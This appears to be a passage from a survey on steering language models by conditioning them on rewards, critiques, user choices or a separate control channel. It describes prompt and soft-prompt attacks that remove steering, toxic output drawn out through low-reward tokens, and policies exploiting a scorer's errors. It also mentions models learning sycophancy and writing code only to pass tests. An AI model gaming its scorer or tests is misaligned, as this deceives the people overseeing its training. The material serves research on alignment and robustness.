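Separate scores also let users request combinations that make no sense and that the training data barely covers. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), people rated over 21,000 answers on five qualities. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94, so a model trained on these ratings would have seen very few answers that were both very helpful and wrong. Length is easier to set independently, because its correlation with helpfulness was only 0.06.

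In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) put several reward values in the prompt and fine-tune one model by supervised learning. At run time, a rule based on a simplified optimisation problem converts the user's preferences into the reward values to request. The researchers report that this took about 10% of the computing time of multi-objective reinforcement learning. The saving is plausible because reinforcement learning normally needs new samples throughout training and may need a separate run for each set of weights.

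Conditional language policy, another method from 2024, also gives one model a vector of weights, but trains it by reinforcement learning against several reward models. It is therefore closely related to the truck policy from the first section. It does not need a separate training run for each preference, but it still depends on optimising the rewards.

### Written feedback as the input

Written feedback can identify a specific fault, such as a missing step in a calculation, while a score only lowers the total. The feedback-conditional policy, proposed in 2025, learns from answers paired with critiques by predicting each answer from the question and the critique it received. At run time, the prompt includes a positive critique. In a further training stage, the model generates answers conditioned on positive critiques, receives new critiques of those answers, and trains on them.

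When a model is conditioned on free text rather than a numeric score, it is harder to know whether an input falls within the range of the training data. A score of 9 on a ten-point scale either appeared in training or did not, but a critique such as "clear, correct and better than any textbook" may contain only familiar words and still describe an answer unlike any the model has seen.

### A separate channel for control

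When the preference is part of the prompt, everything else in the prompt competes with it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this with a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model infers the source from the text so far:

P(next word | text) = sum over sources of P(next word | text, source) × P(source | text)

Suppose a slang word has a probability of 20% on Reddit and 1% on Wikipedia. If a model infers the source from the text, and a few casual sentences lead it to assign a 90% probability to Reddit, it predicts the word with a probability of about 18%. A model that receives "Wikipedia" as a separate input, and has learned to rely on it, would stay at 1% whatever the style of the preceding text. Anyone who can write part of the prompt can shift the first model's predictions but not, in this ideal case, the second's.

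The language model Mancelle-3B has a separate network for its control input. The part of the model that generates text can read from this network but can't change it. The control input lists topics and styles that should or should not appear in the next stretch of about 256 tokens. These come from a vocabulary of 844, built with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks another model's internal activity into features people can often interpret. In training, the features describe the text that actually follows, so they work like a return-to-go. The researchers also spliced documents together, so that the earlier text was a poorer guide to what came next and the model had to use the control input.

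In one test, the researchers steered models towards a concept, then let an attacker add text to the prompt to remove that concept from the answer. One attacker was a language model that proposed new wording and kept what worked. Another was trained separately for each concept with reinforcement learning. A third optimised "soft prompts", which are input vectors that needn't correspond to any words. The closest comparisons use Pythia, an older model of similar size, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same steered conversations.

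| Model and input | Effect kept after proposed wording | Concepts the trained attacker removed | Effect kept after soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, control input fitted to examples | 92% | 2 of 37 | 81% |
| Mancelle, control input from one sentence | 88% | 1 of 33 | 81% |
| Pythia, instruction in the prompt | 85% | 21 of 47 | 33% to 42% |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style scores in the prompt | 73% | 11 of 33 | 33% to 42% |

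Prompting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a much more capable model without this training, kept only 26% of the effect against the first attacker. Training Pythia on steered conversations closed most of that gap, so the separate channel mattered mainly against the stronger attackers. Without an attacker, Pythia with an instruction in the prompt followed the concept more strongly than Mancelle did.

Mancelle's robustness came with a lower score on a standard knowledge test. It scored 35.0%, against 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen, which had over 20 times as much training text. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repeating a small dataset nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computing as the pretraining. An attacker who could write directly into the model's inner layers still removed most of the steering. The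 study did not compare Mancelle with a policy trained against a reward model.

### Learning from one user's past choices

Scores and instructions require users to describe what they want. *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (Lau, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents the Preference Pretrained Transformer, which takes the user's earlier choices as input instead. For each question, the model offers two answers and the user picks one. The model then adds the question, both answers and the choice to its input for later questions, while its weights stay fixed.

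The policy learned from several groups of people with different tastes. It was trained with the DPO loss, except that it also receives earlier choices from the same group as input. Like ICPO in the section on human comparisons, the method therefore accepts a preference at run time but does not learn by imitation.

A few choices can be enough to infer a user's preferences if the user resembles a known group. Suppose two groups rank a pair of answers in opposite order, with a reward difference of 2 each way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, members of the first group pick their group's favourite answer 88% of the time, and members of the second group pick that same answer 12% of the time. One choice shifts the odds between the groups by a factor of about 7, and three consistent choices shift them by a factor of about 400.

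The published test was a small simulation with three groups and four possible answers. Over 15 rounds, the method earned higher rewards than Personalized Soups, which trains a separate model for each group and searches for the best blend. It also did better for simulated users with a mixture of the groups' preferences. But the test questions came from the training set, and Lau and colleagues didn't try the method on a language model.

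They also didn't compare it with fitting a reward model to each user. Such a reward model would probably need more choices from the user, because it can't assume that the user belongs to a known group unless it also learns from other users. But it could represent a taste unlike any in the training data, and the user could check its ratings and correct them. It's much harder to tell from a history of choices how the policy has interpreted them. If someone picks three short answers in a row, the policy may infer that they prefer brevity when they were avoiding mistakes in the longer ones.

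### Who can ask for the bad behaviour?

These methods deliberately train models on bad text. Korbak and colleagues argue that removing it harms a model's abilities, and that a model can learn from such text without imitating it. However, the trained model can then be set to produce the behaviour its developers want to avoid. In Quark, the lowest reward token produced more toxic text than the highest at every stage of training. Dong and colleagues present such control as an advantage, because a game designer may want a rude character.

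A user may want a rude model and could get one by conditioning it on low-reward tokens. A company that runs the model on its own servers can fix the reward token and hide it from users, but it loses that control once the weights are public. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting the vectors that represent the low-reward tokens before release. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem. The rest of the network still contains what it learned under those tokens, and a prompt or further training might bring it out.

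The danger of training with tags has to be weighed against the alternatives, which also leave a model able to produce bad text. An ordinary pretrained model has also learned toxic text, and without tags it produces more of it by default. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty makes bad answers less likely but doesn't reduce their probability to zero. Tests of conditional pretraining give some evidence in favour of tags. Over ten rounds, another language model wrote prompts to draw out bad behaviour. When the behaviour was revealing personal information, the model trained with tags throughout took all ten rounds to become as bad as the model given tags only late in training was after one. Its score was still rising at the end, though, so a more persistent attacker would have drawn out worse behaviour.

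A robust control channel preserves harmful settings as well as safe ones. Mancelle's resistance to text in the prompt is useful if a developer has chosen a safe setting and a user tries to undo it. But if someone has chosen a harmful setting, instructions in the prompt to behave well would presumably have as little effect.

### Exploiting the scorer

*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* compares two ways to make a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image until a classifier is as confident as possible that it shows a cat produces a mess of whiskers, ears and fur. Asking a generative model for an image with the caption "cat" produces a normal-looking picture. By analogy, a conditioned agent should achieve high rewards in ways that people might, without searching for strange actions that the reward model overrates. Human data may also contain values that the reward leaves out.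 If no demonstrator breaks a vase, a policy that imitates them is unlikely to break one, even if the reward ignores vases.

The size of this advantage depends on how strongly each method optimises the score. Suppose one answer in a million uses a trick that makes the scorer wrongly rate it 5 points above all normal answers, which score about the same. The KL-penalised optimum with β = 0.25 multiplies the trick's relative probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the policy uses it almost every time. With β = 1 the factor is only 148, and fewer than one answer in 6,000 uses the trick.

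Conditioning on the top 5% of scores can multiply the trick's probability by at most 20 per round. At that rate, the trick appears in one answer in 50,000 after one round, one in 2,500 after two, one in 125 after three, and 16% of answers after four. After the fifth round, it has replaced everything else. Repeated conditioning therefore doesn't prevent exploitation, but it gives people several rounds to notice the trick and correct the scorer. The essay similarly argues that deception should appear gradually in a model that trains on its own output. It also suggests always drawing part of the training data, for example half, from the original human demonstrations.

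The essay calls its own safety case "suggestive argument sketches" and lists several objections. A small change in how a model represents human behaviour might greatly change what it does. Undesirable behaviour might also be so similar to desirable behaviour that staying close to the data offers little protection. The essay proposes testing the idea on summarisation, where earlier work had found that optimising against a fixed reward model eventually produced summaries people disliked. None of the language-model results above compare conditioning with optimisation in this way, so the claim that conditioning is less prone to this failure rests mostly on theory.

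People can test a separate reward model before training any policy on it. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on two datasets of ratings and checked how often it preferred the better of two answers. On reasoning questions, it was right 54.9% of the time when trained on the older dataset, barely better than guessing, and 90.7% when trained on the newer one. A developer who saw the first result would know not to use that model to judge reasoning. Scoring length separately from helpfulness also makes it easier to spot a model that merely rewards long answers.

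Such a test covers only the answers it includes, while a policy in training may find others. Most of the conditioned systems in this section can also be audited, because an explicit scorer labels their data. Quark inherits any bias in its toxicity classifier, as Lu and colleagues point out, and SteerLM depends on its attribute predictor. But supervised learning on a fixed, labelled log can only copy the scorer's mistakes and can't search for new ones. Quark and the final stage of SteerLM generate new text and score it, so they lose part of that protection.

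### Asking for more than the data contain

A user who wants the best possible answer has reason to request a higher score than any in the data. As with out-of-range returns, training doesn't determine how the model will respond to such a request. Even within the range, the actual score may not track the requested one. *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) found that a diffusion planner's actual return on a simulated hopping robot did not rise smoothly with the requested return.

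*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a language model as a predictor of what text would exist under given conditions, and warns that the model may predict the output of other AI systems without anyone realising. Suppose a prompt asks for a proof far beyond what any human mathematician has written. If the most likely author is an AI, the model may imitate that AI, including any harmful aims it predicts that AI would have. Asking for ordinary, competent human work makes this less likely but limits what the model can contribute.

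An explicit reward model may be equally unreliable when it scores unfamiliar answers, but a developer can have people rate a sample of those answers and add the ratings to the training data. For a conditioned policy to respond meaningfully to a score higher than any in its training data, the developer would first have to collect or generate answers that deserve that score.

### Training with the bad instruction in place

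Inoculation prompting uses the retention of bad modes as a safeguard. When a dataset teaches a useful skill but also has an unwanted trait, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the trait during fine-tuning, then removes the instruction at run time. The model learns to connect the trait with the instruction, much as Korbak's models connect toxic text with the "bad" tag. Unlike in Korbak's approach, the examples don't need sorting, because the same instruction can go in front of all of them.

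Tan and colleagues, who described the technique in 2025, give an example in which every answer in the training data is in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts include an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is absent. This is probably because the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. If the model assigns a 1% probability to answering in Spanish, the training loss is 4.6, and training strongly pushes the model to change its general behavior. If the instruction has already raised the probability to 90%, the loss is 0.1 and little needs to change.

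The technique also reduced a more serious effect, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In separate work that year, Wichers and colleagues used it to reduce how much models learned to be sycophantic or to write code only to pass the given tests.

It works poorly when the instruction doesn't bring out the trait before training, because the model then has to learn the trait anyway. A developer therefore has to know what is wrong with the data and be able to describe it. A prompt that resembles the training instruction can also bring the trait back after training.
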